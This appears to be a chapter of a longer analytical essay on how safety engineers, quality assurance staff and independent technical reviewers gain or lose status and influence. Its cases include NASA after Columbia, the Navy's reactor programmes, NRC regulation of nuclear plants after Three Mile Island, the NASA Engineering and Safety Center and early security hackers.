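Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, who describe these changes, do not quote the people who made them, but the early steps are easy to defend. Programme engineers knew the hardware, and their advice presumably helped the panel make better-informed decisions. There is a real tension between a panel's independence and its involvement in the programme. Still, the programme acquired control of the panel's chair, majority and agenda, while the panel kept its name and its meetings. The programme was then in effect reviewing itself, although an organisation chart would have shown the panel as an additional safety check on the Shuttle.

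The rule about the chair also depended on someone with enough standing objecting when the programme broke it. Apparently nobody objected, or the objections had no effect. The uproar over the votes suggests that the safety engineers still had some support, but by then they were only defending their right to vote in decisions where they could be outvoted.

### Independent of the project but not of the engineers

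Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld set out three principles for organising system safety. Safety engineers need a direct link to decision-makers and influence over their decisions. They need independence from project management, but not from engineering. They also need direct communication channels with most parts of the organisation. These principles come from Leveson's 1995 book, so they were not derived from the Columbia accident, which serves as an example.

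The second principle differs from the usual demand for independence, which would separate safety engineers from designers as well as from project managers. A safety engineer, like Ruth at the brake company, needs to hear what the designers are considering before they decide. Separating safety engineers from both groups protects their judgement but leaves them nothing to assess until the drawings are finished.

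They think NASA got this backwards, because its safety engineers depended on project managers for money but sat in a quality assurance organisation, away from the design engineers. Quality assurance was often one of the less prestigious groups in engineering, and system safety took on its low standing. They report that colleagues often stigmatised or ignored system safety engineers and sometimes ostracised them. They give no numbers, and they relied partly on current and former NASA safety engineers, who knew the situation well but were hardly neutral.

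The placement also changed the safety work. NASA came to rely on a method that examines how each component could fail on its own. It is useful for reliability but poor at finding accidents caused by interactions between parts that all work as designed. The safety standards served as guidelines that each project could tailor. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld saw signs of what they call cosmetic system safety, in which engineers keep careful hazard logs that justify decisions the project has already made. An engineer who reads such logs will probably think less of the people who write them, so low status can lead to poor work, which can lower status further.

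Kiessling and colleagues found more encouraging evidence at Marshall. In a 2004 culture survey by an outside firm, employees' ratings put the centre in the 88th percentile for safety climate and the 73rd for passing safety concerns upwards. The survey took place a year after the accident, when everyone at NASA was thinking about safety, and a centre can have a good safety climate among employees in general but a weak safety office. Still, the results suggest that indifference among colleagues does not fully explain the safety staff's trouble.

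### The Navy's reactors and submarines

The Board compared NASA with organisations that had largely avoided accidents with dangerous technology. One was Naval Reactors, a joint Navy and Department of Energy organisation that manages the nuclear propulsion of American warships from research to disposal. The nuclear fleet had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy's conventional steam plants did much worse, with the boiler explosions that Perrow described. Reactors and boilers fail in different ways, but the contrast makes it less likely that military discipline alone explains the reactors' record.

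At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are separate from the managers who worry about cost and schedule, and only those engineers can waive a requirement. The director serves for at least eight years, longer than most project managers could wait for a successor. Senior headquarters staff routinely rotate through field posts. When nobody expresses a minority opinion, managers have to look for objections themselves. Contractors put their recommendations in formal written reports, which other experts review, and the programme records why each requirement exists.

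However, Naval Reactors has no separate safety organisation. Kiessling and colleagues explain that it "mainstreamed" safety by making it part of every line and staff job. So in the Board's best example of independent authority, the power to refuse belongs to engineers rather than to safety specialists as such. This fits well with Leveson's second principle, but less well with the idea that NASA's safety office would have gained status from a bigger budget and a veto.

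SUBSAFE is closer to what people usually mean by an independent check. The Navy set up the programme two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, to certify that submarines would keep out water and could recover if they flooded. It limited how deep uncertified submarines could go and how they could manoeuvre. To depart from a requirement, a programme manager needs approval from both the body with final authority over technical requirements and the body that verifies compliance. The Board found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers and was relatively immune to budget pressure.

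Letting uncertified submarines sail but not dive deep seems especially clever. People hesitate to use a veto that can only ground a vessel completely, because it is so disruptive. A depth limit gives the captain a constant incentive to obtain the certificate, without the certifiers having to win a confrontation. According to Kiessling and colleagues, the Navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since 1963, so the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was presumably uncertified. SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery, though, and leaves fires, weapons and reactors to others. It is easier to defend a short list of requirements than to guard against everything that might go wrong with a shuttle.

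The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that reviews Air Force launches and formally tells the Air Force by letter whether each vehicle is ready. It has its own laboratories, so it does not have to rely on the contractors' analysis. The Board credited it with helping to reduce the launch failure rate to 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. But military and commercial launches differ in their rockets, payloads and budgets, so the review is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

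The Board looked for what successful organisations had in common but did not look for organisations that had the same structure and failed, which weakens its comparison. It noted how many of the Aerospace Corporation's technical staff had advanced degrees, but it did not describe how Naval Reactors or SUBSAFE selected their people. If those organisations' engineers were unusually good, their ability may explain some of the respect that the Board attributed to their independence. The Navy also buys and operates its own submarines, so it can decide to wait, whereas commercial reactor operators have customers to supply and an outside regulator to satisfy.

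### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The Board's main recommendation, which followed the Navy's example, was an independent engineering authority that would set the Shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. The last two powers bear directly on Columbia, because NASA had not always classed the loss of foam as an anomaly. Headquarters would pay for the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the Shuttle programme's safety staff.

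NASA stopped making its programmes pay for the safety organisations that assessed them, and gave those organisations more resources. It also founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent technical assessments. In March 2005 it issued a plan for an Independent Technical Authority. Senior engineers known as technical warrant holders would set the requirements for a particular system and approve any changes to them. Other engineers, known as trusted agents, would work for the warrant holders while keeping their project jobs.

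NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to look for weaknesses in the plan. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) began with four ways the authority could fail: it could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long to decide, or make good decisions that had no effect. The researchers derived about 250 specific risks from these four. They included excessive caution and delay because both would lose the authority its support within NASA. An authority that can stop work therefore has to be able to keep that power after wrongly blocking work as well as after wrongly approving it, a problem the Board's report covers much less.

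They then built a computer model of the Shuttle programme. It was a system dynamics model, a set of equations for how quantities such as staff experience, schedule pressure and workload affect one another over time. The model had nine linked parts, one of which represented the new authority. They ran it 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the authority by up to 30 per cent either way, to see how much the results depended on those inputs.

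In more than 75 per cent of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness and credibility quickly rose to the maximum, declined slowly as success made people complacent and safety analyses got worse, and then levelled off. In the other runs it also began well, but its credibility soon fell and kept falling, and accidents became frequent. In the model, NASA then spent more on safety, but the authority had already lost too much credibility for the money to help. The overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

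### How too much work destroys authority

In the model, the collapse results from a loop between workload and the quality of investigations. Suppose a group of trusted agents has 60 hours a week left after project work. A proper investigation takes 10 hours, and six new problems normally arrive each week, so the agents can just keep up.

Then eight problems arrive in one week. The agents spend seven and a half hours on each and appear to clear all eight, but they missed something in two of them, and those two come back the following week along with eight new ones. The agents now have ten problems and six hours for each, and half of the repairs fail. In the third week only the usual six new problems arrive, but the five failed repairs also come back, so the agents have 11 problems, more than at the height of the surge.

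Working faster helped at first and then made matters worse. With 20 extra hours in the first week, the agents could have investigated all eight problems properly. By the third week they would need 50, and their colleagues in the projects would have begun to notice that the authority's answers were unreliable. The numbers are invented, but Dulac and colleagues describe this mechanism. They concluded that the authority should spread its technical decisions among more people.

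They also noticed that although the warrant holders had their own budgets and chain of management, the trusted agents still had to satisfy project managers. Safety staff outside the authority also produced many of the analyses it relied on. NASA's warrant holders were therefore signing off on information from people who lacked their independence. Marshall had the same problem, where the safety office had to borrow its expertise.

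### Recruitment as a warning sign

The researchers looked for a measure that could warn NASA of a collapse early. In their model, the number of waivers, an obvious candidate, rose sharply only after risk had already begun to climb. The number of problems under investigation was more useful because it rose at about the same time as risk. However, people may stop reporting problems to an authority they no longer trust, and the falling number would then look like an improvement.

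The authority's credibility would be the most direct sign, but nobody can measure it, so Dulac and colleagues proposed using its ability to keep recruiting the "best of the best" as a substitute. Employees know which assignments their organisation regards as important. If the best engineers stop applying to become warrant holders, they have probably noticed that the authority is losing influence, perhaps before managers at headquarters have. NASA could track the quality of the people in these posts, how long they stayed and who applied to replace them.

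This idea is sensible and easy to try, but it would need some care, because applications might also fall when another company is hiring or when a programme nears its end. It also depends on managers recognising the best engineers and being honest about losing them. The researchers wrote the model's equations so that the authority's prestige helps it attract good engineers, which means the simulation cannot confirm that engineers behave this way.

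The results as a whole also come from a model built on the researchers' assumptions, not from a field test. The 75 per cent is the share of runs that succeeded within the range of inputs they chose, not the probability that NASA's plan would work. A less generous baseline for staff or resources would presumably have produced more collapses. The researchers drew their assumptions from NASA's plan, accident reports, books, interviews and Leveson's long experience of the agency, all of which also shaped the theory that the model illustrates. The programme that ran the new authority paid for part of the work, though the researchers were critical of its design.

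The graphs also cover an implausibly long simulated period of 1,000 months, or about 83 years. In the successful runs, a serious accident happens around month 850, which the 2005 paper attributes to problems with ageing vehicles. But Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation*, explain that they inserted an accident near the end of the runs. That accident shows how the simulated agency reacts to a shock, not when one would happen.

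For the later project, they interviewed 44 NASA employees and modelled the development of new spacecraft. In this model, giving safety staff more influence greatly improved safety and made the work only slightly slower and more expensive. Enforcing the schedule strictly changed the completion date by less than two per cent and greatly harmed safety. These results support the Board's case, but they come from the same group and the same kind of model. The researchers also warned that their model of the technical authority, based on the plan of March 2005, no longer matched the agency's structure because NASA had reorganised so quickly.

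## The view that status comes from licences and regulators

NASA created its technical authority and could reorganise it without an outside regulator's consent. The owner of an American nuclear power plant has less freedom because it needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees civil reactors. The licence comes with rules about who may run the plant, who must check the work and how the company may treat employees who report problems.

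These rules suggest another explanation of status. A company can't abolish a job that the law requires, so the job should survive budget cuts and new executives. This fits Pinder's conclusion that regulation outlasts the support of senior managers. If candidates have to pass an outside examination, the company can't fill the job with whoever is free, and colleagues have some reason to trust the person who holds it. And if a government inspector may read that person's reports, a manager who wants to ignore them has to think about how to explain it later.

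The weakness of this view is that a law can require a company to employ someone without requiring anyone there to listen to them. Civil nuclear power is a good place to look for this, because the NRC has required the same jobs at many companies, which can then be compared. The Navy's reactors don't allow that comparison because a single organisation manages them.

### Whom the rules help

Part 55 of the NRC's regulations puts reactor operators in the strongest position. Nobody may work the controls of a commercial reactor without a personal licence, which requires a medical check, a written examination and an operating test. A senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct the other operators. In an emergency, staff may depart from the conditions of the plant's licence to protect the public, but only if a senior operator approves, and an unlicensed plant manager cannot give that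 approval.

The employer still has a good deal of control over an operator's licence. The licence covers a particular plant, and it lapses if the operator leaves the company or the company decides that the operator no longer needs it. Unlike a company doctor, who is still a doctor after resigning, an operator who resigns has to qualify again at the next plant.

The NRC licenses the operators who run a plant, but it has no equivalent licence for the engineers who check the plant's safety. The operators' licence might help those engineers indirectly, as airline pilots helped human factors engineers in Perrow's account. But American reactor operators already held federal licences when Perrow described their low status, which counts against this view. The NRC made the licensing examination harder after 1979, though, so he may have been describing operators who had passed the easier one.

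Quality assurance staff are not licensed, but regulations require that they have some independence. Under Appendix B of the NRC's reactor regulations, as copied on the website CustomsMobile, they must have enough authority and freedom to identify quality problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that others have carried them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The rules for storing spent fuel, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), have almost the same wording.

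The effect of Criterion I depends heavily on the word "sufficient", which the company interprets first and an inspector perhaps years later. The clause also doesn't mention a power to stop work. It helps the person who checks a weld against the drawing more than the person who thinks the drawing is wrong.

The third protection covers any employee, including a design engineer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011) bans reactor owners, their contractors and their subcontractors from punishing people, whether by dismissal or through their pay and conditions, for activities such as reporting a possible violation. A parallel rule, eCFR's *Employee protection*, also binds companies that hold an approval for a standard reactor design. In 1986, after a plant owner had disputed whether the ban covered internal reports, the NRC told Duke Power that it protected employees even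 if they reported problems only to their own employer, according to the NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*. Protecting internal reports matters because most safety arguments stay within the company.

If Martin had worked at a reactor instead of a brake company, the appraisal that called him inflexible could have become evidence against his employer, at least if it had cost him a pay rise. This rule still wouldn't have made his colleagues bring him their drawings earlier. Someone who needs it has usually lost the argument already. It may do more for people who never invoke it, by making managers careful about how they treat objections, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

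### New jobs after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators, who held NRC licences, misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Investigators concluded that similar events at other plants should have served as a warning. Plants had reported about 90 unsafe events in 1970 and more than 3,000 a year by the late 1970s, according to *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* by the management researcher Alfred Marcus (1988).

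The NRC responded partly by requiring each plant to have a shift technical advisor, someone with a technical degree or equivalent training who could help the shift supervisor understand what the reactor was doing. The advisor had no authority to give orders. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to give the job to a suitably qualified senior operator. Operators can hardly ignore an advisor who also supervises them, but the plant loses the second opinion of someone who isn't busy running it.

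From September 1980 the NRC also required newly licensed plants to have an independent safety engineering group. Plants already had part-time safety review committees. Each new group was to have five full-time engineers, though the reason for that number was never clear. They would study incidents at their own plant and at similar ones and recommend ways to prevent them. They worked at the plant but reported to someone elsewhere in the company who was not responsible for producing power. Five engineers could cost a plant more than half a million dollars a year. In status terms the rule was ambitious, because it tried to give each plant on-site critics whom the plant manager did not control.

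In 1979 the plant owners set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include employees of other companies' plants to assess each plant, and it reports the results to the company's chief executive. A bad assessment therefore comes from people who run reactors themselves and reaches someone who can change budgets and careers. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, a 1984 report to Congress by NRC staff members Altman, Ankrum and Brach, judged INPO's reviews of construction projects more comprehensive than any other professional association's, but no substitute for the NRC's own oversight.

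INPO's effect on a plant's own safety staff is less clear. A poor assessment may vindicate a safety manager whom everyone had ignored, or the manager may lose their job because of it.

### One requirement at thirteen plants

Marcus studied how plants responded to the independent safety groups. His team compared the administrative rules of 24 of the 72 US plants licensed at the end of 1981 with the NRC's standard text. They chose all six plants licensed since the accident and 18 others at random. They then visited 13 plants, including those six, and conducted 80 interviews with safety review staff in 1982. They needed the interviews because the documents were often incomplete or wrong.

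Marcus called five of the plants rule-bound because they did what the NRC's text required and little more. He called the other eight autonomous because they had adapted the requirement to their own circumstances or acted before they had to. At least three members of the team took part in the classification, and Marcus checked it with NRC officials and the people the team had interviewed.

Two of the rule-bound plants had copied the NRC's model exactly. Their safety engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of the group's recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger about a quarter of an inch apart to show how much of it the plant had acted on.

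Two of the autonomous plants had voluntarily set up an almost identical group, also with five engineers on site who reported to head office. Staff there described the engineers as people with years of operating experience who understood what was possible and could tell whether something was significant. The plants carried out the engineers' recommendations promptly.

Marcus attributed the difference to how the plants had adopted the groups. In his view, managers resisted an arrangement that the NRC had forced on them but understood and accepted one they had worked out themselves. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two pairs of plants also differed in other ways. The plants with the car-park offices were new, whereas the plants that volunteered had opened before the accident. A new plant has few veterans to spare, and the whole industry was short of skilled people at the time.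 The respected engineers may have been respected because they had run reactors. A company that volunteers to pay for five safety engineers also presumably wants their advice.

The six new plants make a fairer comparison, since the law required all of them to have a group. Two copied the NRC's text. Two added the five engineers to their quality assurance staff, which blurred a distinction that mattered to the NRC, because it wanted the group to challenge the plant's procedures, not just enforce them. The last two were setting up a new safety department headed by a vice-president who reported directly to the company's president. The NRC could make sure that the jobs existed, but the companies decided how important they were. Under the same legal duty, one company put its safety engineers in the car park and another put them under a vice-president.

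### Whether the freedom or the safety came first

Marcus's main claim was that autonomy made plants safer. He measured safety mostly by the number of unsafe events each plant reported to the NRC.

| Average unsafe events reported per plant | Five rule-bound plants | Eight autonomous plants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 | 43.2 |
| 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 | 63.9 |
| 1983 | 98.6 | 56.0 | 42.6 |

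The rule-bound plants also reported about three times as many events caused by human error in 1982, an average of 34 compared with 11. Both groups ran at about the same share of their capacity, so lower output does not explain the autonomous plants' better record. The number of serious events hardly differed, averaging 4.4 at the rule-bound plants and 3.5 at the autonomous ones.

However, the rule-bound plants already had nearly twice as many events in 1981, before most of the new arrangements could have had much effect. A companion paper, *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation* (Marcus, 1988), showed that a plant's 1981 record alone correctly predicted how 11 of the 13 plants would respond to the requirement. Marcus suggested that the NRC was less willing to grant exceptions to a plant with a poor record, and that its managers felt safer copying the official text because they could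 then share the blame if anything went wrong. On this account, poor records persist because they make managers follow the rules mechanically, and good records persist because they earn managers more freedom.

To test the second half of each cycle, he estimated how well the plants' responses predicted later events after controlling for the events of 1981. For 1982, the responses still made a significant difference of about 40 events per plant. For 1983, he could not separate the influence of the responses from that of the earlier events. He wrote that his interpretation "does not establish causality".

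The table gives further reason to doubt that autonomy made the plants safer. The gap between the two groups widened in 1982 but was back to its original size by 1983. If autonomy had helped, one would expect the gap to stay wide or grow as the new safety groups settled in. It seems more likely that some plants were better run, and that their managers both had fewer accidents and made better use of safety engineers. With only 13 plants, one or two bad years could also explain the change. Some plants report events more readily than others, and managers who are nervous about the regulator may report everything.

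Marcus's interviews are better evidence about status than his counts of unsafe events, which reveal little about how colleagues regarded the safety engineers. His contrast between the ignored and the respected groups comes from four plants, and the managers who praised the respected groups were responsible for them. But the plant manager with the stack of papers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little he had done. If Marcus's vicious cycle is even partly real, it counts against this view of status, because a compulsory safety group would have the least influence at the plants that need it most.

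### Quality assurance as a hurdle

Critics often say that compulsory roles turn into paperwork, and American reactor construction is good evidence for this. From 1969, anyone applying to build a reactor had to describe a quality assurance programme that met 18 criteria, including the one on independence. Congress asked for the 1984 report because several projects had nevertheless run into serious trouble. Altman and colleagues examined four of them, Marble Hill, South Texas, Zimmer and Diablo Canyon, and compared them with three that seemed to have gone well. In some cases the troubled companies had not carried out the programme they had described.

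Some senior managers regarded quality assurance as an overhead that might also slow construction. At one utility, senior managers had been warned that the quality assurance manager might try to build an "empire", and they repeatedly refused his requests for more inspectors. He turned out to be right about how many he needed. Elsewhere, quality assurance staff told managers about problems such as badly patched concrete, but the managers did not seem to listen or believe them. Some of these staff had three or four layers of management between them and the executive in charge, and bad news became milder at each layer.

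The legal requirement was part of the problem. Some managers treated it as a hurdle, and believed they had done their duty once they had a written manual, an independent quality assurance manager and layers of procedures. They might otherwise have noticed that they needed someone to tell them whether the builders were following the design. A requirement can therefore lower a job's status if it leads managers to think of the job as something they do for the government.

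Their fear of delay was also exaggerated. Altman and colleagues cite a 1979 University of Texas study of ten power plants under construction, in which the average worker lost 2.66 hours a week waiting for inspections, 5.70 hours redoing work and 6.27 hours because materials weren't available. Better inspection might have prevented some of the rework, although some of it came from design changes that inspectors couldn't have prevented.

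At one of the more successful projects, quality assurance staff had direct access to an executive vice-president, who also took the line managers on a retreat to discuss how to improve quality. Florida Power and Light, which built its St. Lucie 2 reactor in about six years, made its quality control inspectors part of the construction organisation and had a separate quality assurance group check their work. The usual friction then arose between the inspectors and the quality assurance group, and the builders no longer saw the inspectors as the enemy. This arrangement resembles Leveson's advice to keep safety engineers close to the engineers and away from the project's managers, though here the inspectors were close to the managers too.

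Too much confidence in quality assurance could also do harm. Some executives stopped overseeing parts of the project because they assumed the quality assurance programme would take care of them, but they hadn't given the programme enough staff or access to do so.

Altman and colleagues knew which projects had failed when they looked for causes, so they may have found bad management partly because they expected it. One of their three successes, Palo Verde, later faced fines after an NRC inspection found problems, mostly in preparing the plant to start up. The report was also hard on the NRC, so the regulator does not seem to have been blaming managers to excuse itself.

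Before the NRC stationed resident inspectors at construction sites, its inspectors visited only occasionally and focused more on documents than on the work itself. They were also slow to act on construction faults, because they reasoned that a reactor without fuel endangered nobody and that tests would reveal any defects before startup. A company could satisfy these inspectors by keeping its files in order, so the paperwork came at least partly from what they chose to look at. The report recommended that inspectors judge performance instead. It also favoured inspection teams from several disciplines, which were better at recognising when separate faults had a common cause.

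When the NRC did act, it could make quality assurance matter a great deal. It stopped work at some projects, and at one it let construction resume only in stages, each examined by inspectors. In early 1984 a licensing board refused Commonwealth Edison an operating licence for its finished reactor at Byron, Illinois, because of failings in its quality assurance. The plant later got its licence, but executives who heard about the refusal probably took their quality assurance managers' reports more seriously. This is the strongest backing a regulator can give, and it requires a regulator willing to delay a project on which a company has already spent billions of dollars.

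### Changes to the NRC since 2025

This willingness has become less certain. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reorganise and cut staff, and rewrite its regulations, issuing final rules by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters of the order argue that slow and costly licensing has kept safe reactors from being built. They may be right about many individual rules, and companies would find it easier to take the required documents seriously if the regulator stopped demanding pointless ones.

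The rules that protect checkers were still in force in the summer of 2026. CustomsMobile's copy of Appendix B still included the wording on independence from cost and schedule when checked on 26 August. eCFR's *Employee protection* for companies that handle nuclear material, with amendments up to July, still banned retaliation. The ban on retaliation is more secure than the independence of quality assurance staff, because Congress put the ban into a statute, U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, which the NRC cannot repeal, while the independence comes from a regulation that the NRC can change.

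The experience of the 1980s suggests that the wording of the rules matters less than the people who enforce them. Altman and colleagues wanted the NRC to examine whether applicants could manage a project before they started building, since it had given permits to some companies that clearly couldn't. Such an examination takes experienced staff and time, and the new deadlines leave less time. INPO does not depend on the NRC's budget, so its assessments may make up for some of the loss. But companies have probably cooperated with INPO partly because they preferred its criticism to the NRC's, and a weaker NRC would give them less reason to cooperate.

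The 1984 report also listed conditions under which the old construction problems could return, including owners and contractors without nuclear experience, a boom in orders that overwhelmed the industry and the NRC, a long gap in construction that left few experienced people, and government actions that undermined quality. The gap has already happened, as the United States has finished only a handful of reactors since the mid-1990s. If the boom that the order is meant to encourage arrives, many new projects will have to hire quality assurance managers who have never seen a reactor built, and those managers will need the inspectors' support more than their predecessors did.

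## The view that status comes from expertise and recruitment

The safety engineers who Marcus found were respected had nearly the same job and reporting line as the ignored ones in the car park, but they had years of operating experience. Perhaps engineers simply respect a checker who knows the system as well as they do, can produce independent analysis, and could have had the design job.

Ruth, who designed the previous generation of brakes, meets all three conditions. When a checker who has never designed anything objects, designers will wonder whether the checker has found a real danger or misread a drawing, even though such a checker may be right just as often. This would also explain why Perrow wanted promising designers to serve a tour of duty with the specialists, and why the MIT researchers proposed watching recruitment for signs that NASA's technical authority was failing.

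If this view is right, admired engineers without a veto should have more influence than unknown engineers with one. NASA and the software industry have both tried something like the first arrangement.

### Cold water and an empty gun

David Woods, who studies how people in complex systems notice trouble, advised the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Congressional staff checking NASA's reforms then asked him how to design a safety organisation. Woods (2012) writes in *How to design a safety organization* that the question caught him off guard.

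He begins with why the job is hard. Safety staff raise questions that hold up production, which he calls "cold water". When line managers ask how to deal with the danger and still meet their deadlines, the safety staff have little to suggest, which he calls an "empty gun". Managers learn to work around them. After an accident the safety staff feel bold enough to object again, but production pressure returns as people forget the accident.

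A veto gives safety staff more power to block a design, but it doesn't help them solve the problem. For that, they need people who understand the system well enough to propose a fix that is feasible for the project.

Woods argued that a safety organisation must be independent, involved, informed and informative. An independent organisation has a budget that senior managers don't control and leaders chosen outside the chain of command, and it challenges those managers' assumptions about risk. An involved one takes part in selected everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers, reviewing readiness and deciding what counts as an anomaly. To be informed, it must find out how people actually do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine. To be informative, it must use this knowledge to change decisions. Woods thought the strongest test was whether it could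 identify which safety investments should come first.

It is hard for safety staff to be both independent of a project and involved in it. Those who work with it every week learn a great deal but may come to share its assumptions. Staff at headquarters can question those assumptions more easily, but they may know the project only through statistics. Woods warned that managers who feel threatened can keep safety staff busy "tabulating irrelevant counts". He wanted the safety group to be "quasi-independent", with enough distance to question decisions and enough contact to know what is happening.

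He seems to have come to see the conflict more clearly over time. In a statement to a U.S. Senate committee in October 2003, he named only independence, involvement and information, and called them mutually reinforcing. In the later chapter, he added the fourth requirement and wrote that the four conflict, though he still hoped a good design could make them support one another.

A substantial budget was central to that design. Woods wanted the safety organisation to spend it on helping line managers, for example by training people to respond to anomalies. He called it a paradox that investment in safety matters most when an organisation can least afford it. In 2003 he asked Congress to fund NASA's safety organisation directly and to make its leaders answer to people Congress designated. This went further than the Board, which was content for NASA headquarters to provide the funding.

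Woods also compared safety margins to a fishery, which each boat has a reason to overfish. The political economist Elinor Ostrom had found that communities often manage such resources well through several bodies with overlapping authority, and that a single body in command tends to do worse. Woods saw his safety organisation as one more such body. The comparison may be too hopeful, because managers, unlike fishermen who can see their catch shrinking, often learn that a safety margin has gone only when something breaks.

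The congressional staff had asked how successful organisations dealt with these dilemmas, but Woods replied with four principles and didn't name an organisation that met them all. His Senate statement called for leaders with expertise in organisational decision-making, systems approaches to safety and human factors. Such people might see that a programme was drifting into danger, but rocket engineers might still doubt their knowledge of rockets, whereas NASA chose people whom the rocket engineers already respected.

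### NASA's pool of experts

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), which NASA announced in 2003 shortly before the Board reported, tests and analyses problems in high-risk projects. In SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center*, NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised it the authority to exert "direct operational influence on any agency mission". In practice it mostly gives advice. According to a NASA set of questions and answers, programme managers remain responsible for safety and the centre adds an independent technical review.

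The centre has a small core staff and borrows most of its experts. A director and a review board lead it, and the board approves requests and final reports. NASA's *NESC Organization Structure* describes the Technical Fellows, the agency's senior technical experts, who assemble teams in fields such as propulsion, software and human factors. Each NASA centre also has a resident NESC chief engineer who follows local programmes. According to NASA's *Technical Update* (2023), about 1,100 team members were available that year, of whom 73 per cent came from NASA, 21 per cent from industry and 4 per cent from universities.

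This arrangement may make recruitment easier, because a good designer can work on an assessment without giving up design. Designers whose work is under review may also know that they could be the reviewers next time. However, a specialist who reviews a colleague's work and will soon need that colleague's help has some reason to be lenient.

Programmes and NASA's safety offices can ask the NASA Engineering and Safety Center for an assessment. The centre also examines technical concerns raised by individual employees, using money that doesn't come from any single programme, as SpaceNews reported when the centre published its first results. The journalist Amy Klamper put its budget at about $50 million a year in an interview with its first director, Ralph Roe. Its functions also include taking alternative technical opinions to senior management, according to *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges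 of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center*. No similar body was available to the engineers who tried and failed to get pictures of Columbia in orbit.

An undated NASA planning document made the agency's safety organisations the centre's main customer and source of funds. By 2023 the centre's organisation chart placed it under the Chief Engineer. That placement kept the centre close to engineering, as Leveson advised, and probably made engineers more likely to accept it.

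Programmes didn't accept the centre at once. Tim Wilson, who joined in 2003 and later became director, recalled in the 2023 report that staff had to "elbow [their] way to the table" because programmes feared the centre would cause delays. "You have to produce some results before folks respect you," he said. By 2023 the centre had completed more than 1,200 assessments and had over 160 requests in progress.

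The centre earned some of this respect by producing its own data. A growing number of US Navy fighter pilots were becoming unwell in flight, and nobody understood why. Between 2018 and 2021 the centre built new sensors, and NASA test pilots wore them on more than 100 flights. The team found that the pressure and flow of the pilots' air supply often didn't match their breathing. In another project, the centre found that a standard method of predicting how cracks grow in high-pressure tanks was too optimistic, and it supplied corrections for the software engineers use. A safety office that had to rely on the engineering directorate for its opinions, as Marshall's did before Columbia, could hardly have done either project.

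Wilson also described how the centre handles the conflict Woods identified. Its people do routine work with the programmes, so they already know the hardware when something goes wrong, but they build their own computer models alongside the programmes' own. If the results differ, everyone has something specific to investigate.

Wilson was describing his own organisation in its anniversary report, so his account is probably flattering. The number of requests is also an uncertain sign of respect, because programmes don't pay for the centre's work and their managers might welcome free help from people they don't especially admire.

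Outside reviewers saw less change. According to SpaceRef, the Return to Flight Task Group, which checked NASA's response to Columbia, counted the centre as an independent source of assessments and concluded that the agency had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations. But seven of the group's 26 members added a much harsher statement, which blamed poor leadership for lasting cultural problems and declining engineering rigour (Harwood, 2005, *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*). The centre was then less than two years old, so this is a reason to doubt that experts can change an agency quickly, but it is weak evidence about what they can do in 20 years.

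The crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner in 2024 is more troubling. Its thrusters failed, and its two astronauts stayed on the space station for months. An independent investigation, quoted by Aerospace America, found that NASA had kept too little contact with Boeing's work to acquire the knowledge it needed "to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that NASA put the flight in the same category as the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

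The centre had worked with the commercial crew programme for years, and the agency could call on hundreds of specialists in propulsion and other fields. Apparently that didn't make up for the lack of people who knew this particular spacecraft. A checker needs to know the system itself as well as the field.

The centre may also have fewer experts to draw on. It was still publishing its work in NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*, but most of its specialists come from the agency's own staff. NASA's safety panel has warned that budget cuts would leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

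### How hackers became professionals

Security researchers, who look for software flaws that an attacker could use, began without the budget or introduction that NASA could give its experts. In the early 1990s, many were amateurs whom software companies regarded as vandals or criminals. They had no veto, and no regulator required anyone to listen to them.

Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman describe how this changed in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), a history of the professional security hacker. Hackers published flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993, where other specialists could check their claims and anyone could see who was good. But companies also had to believe that a person who could break into their systems wouldn't do so. Hackers used labels such as "white hat" and "grey hat" to distinguish themselves from criminals, and argued that publishing flaws served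 the public because it forced companies to fix them.

In May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, testified to a US Senate committee under their hacker names. They said they could make the internet unusable within half an hour. The senators treated them as experts, and in 2000 the group became part of @stake, a security consultancy. One member, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, later ran research programmes for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

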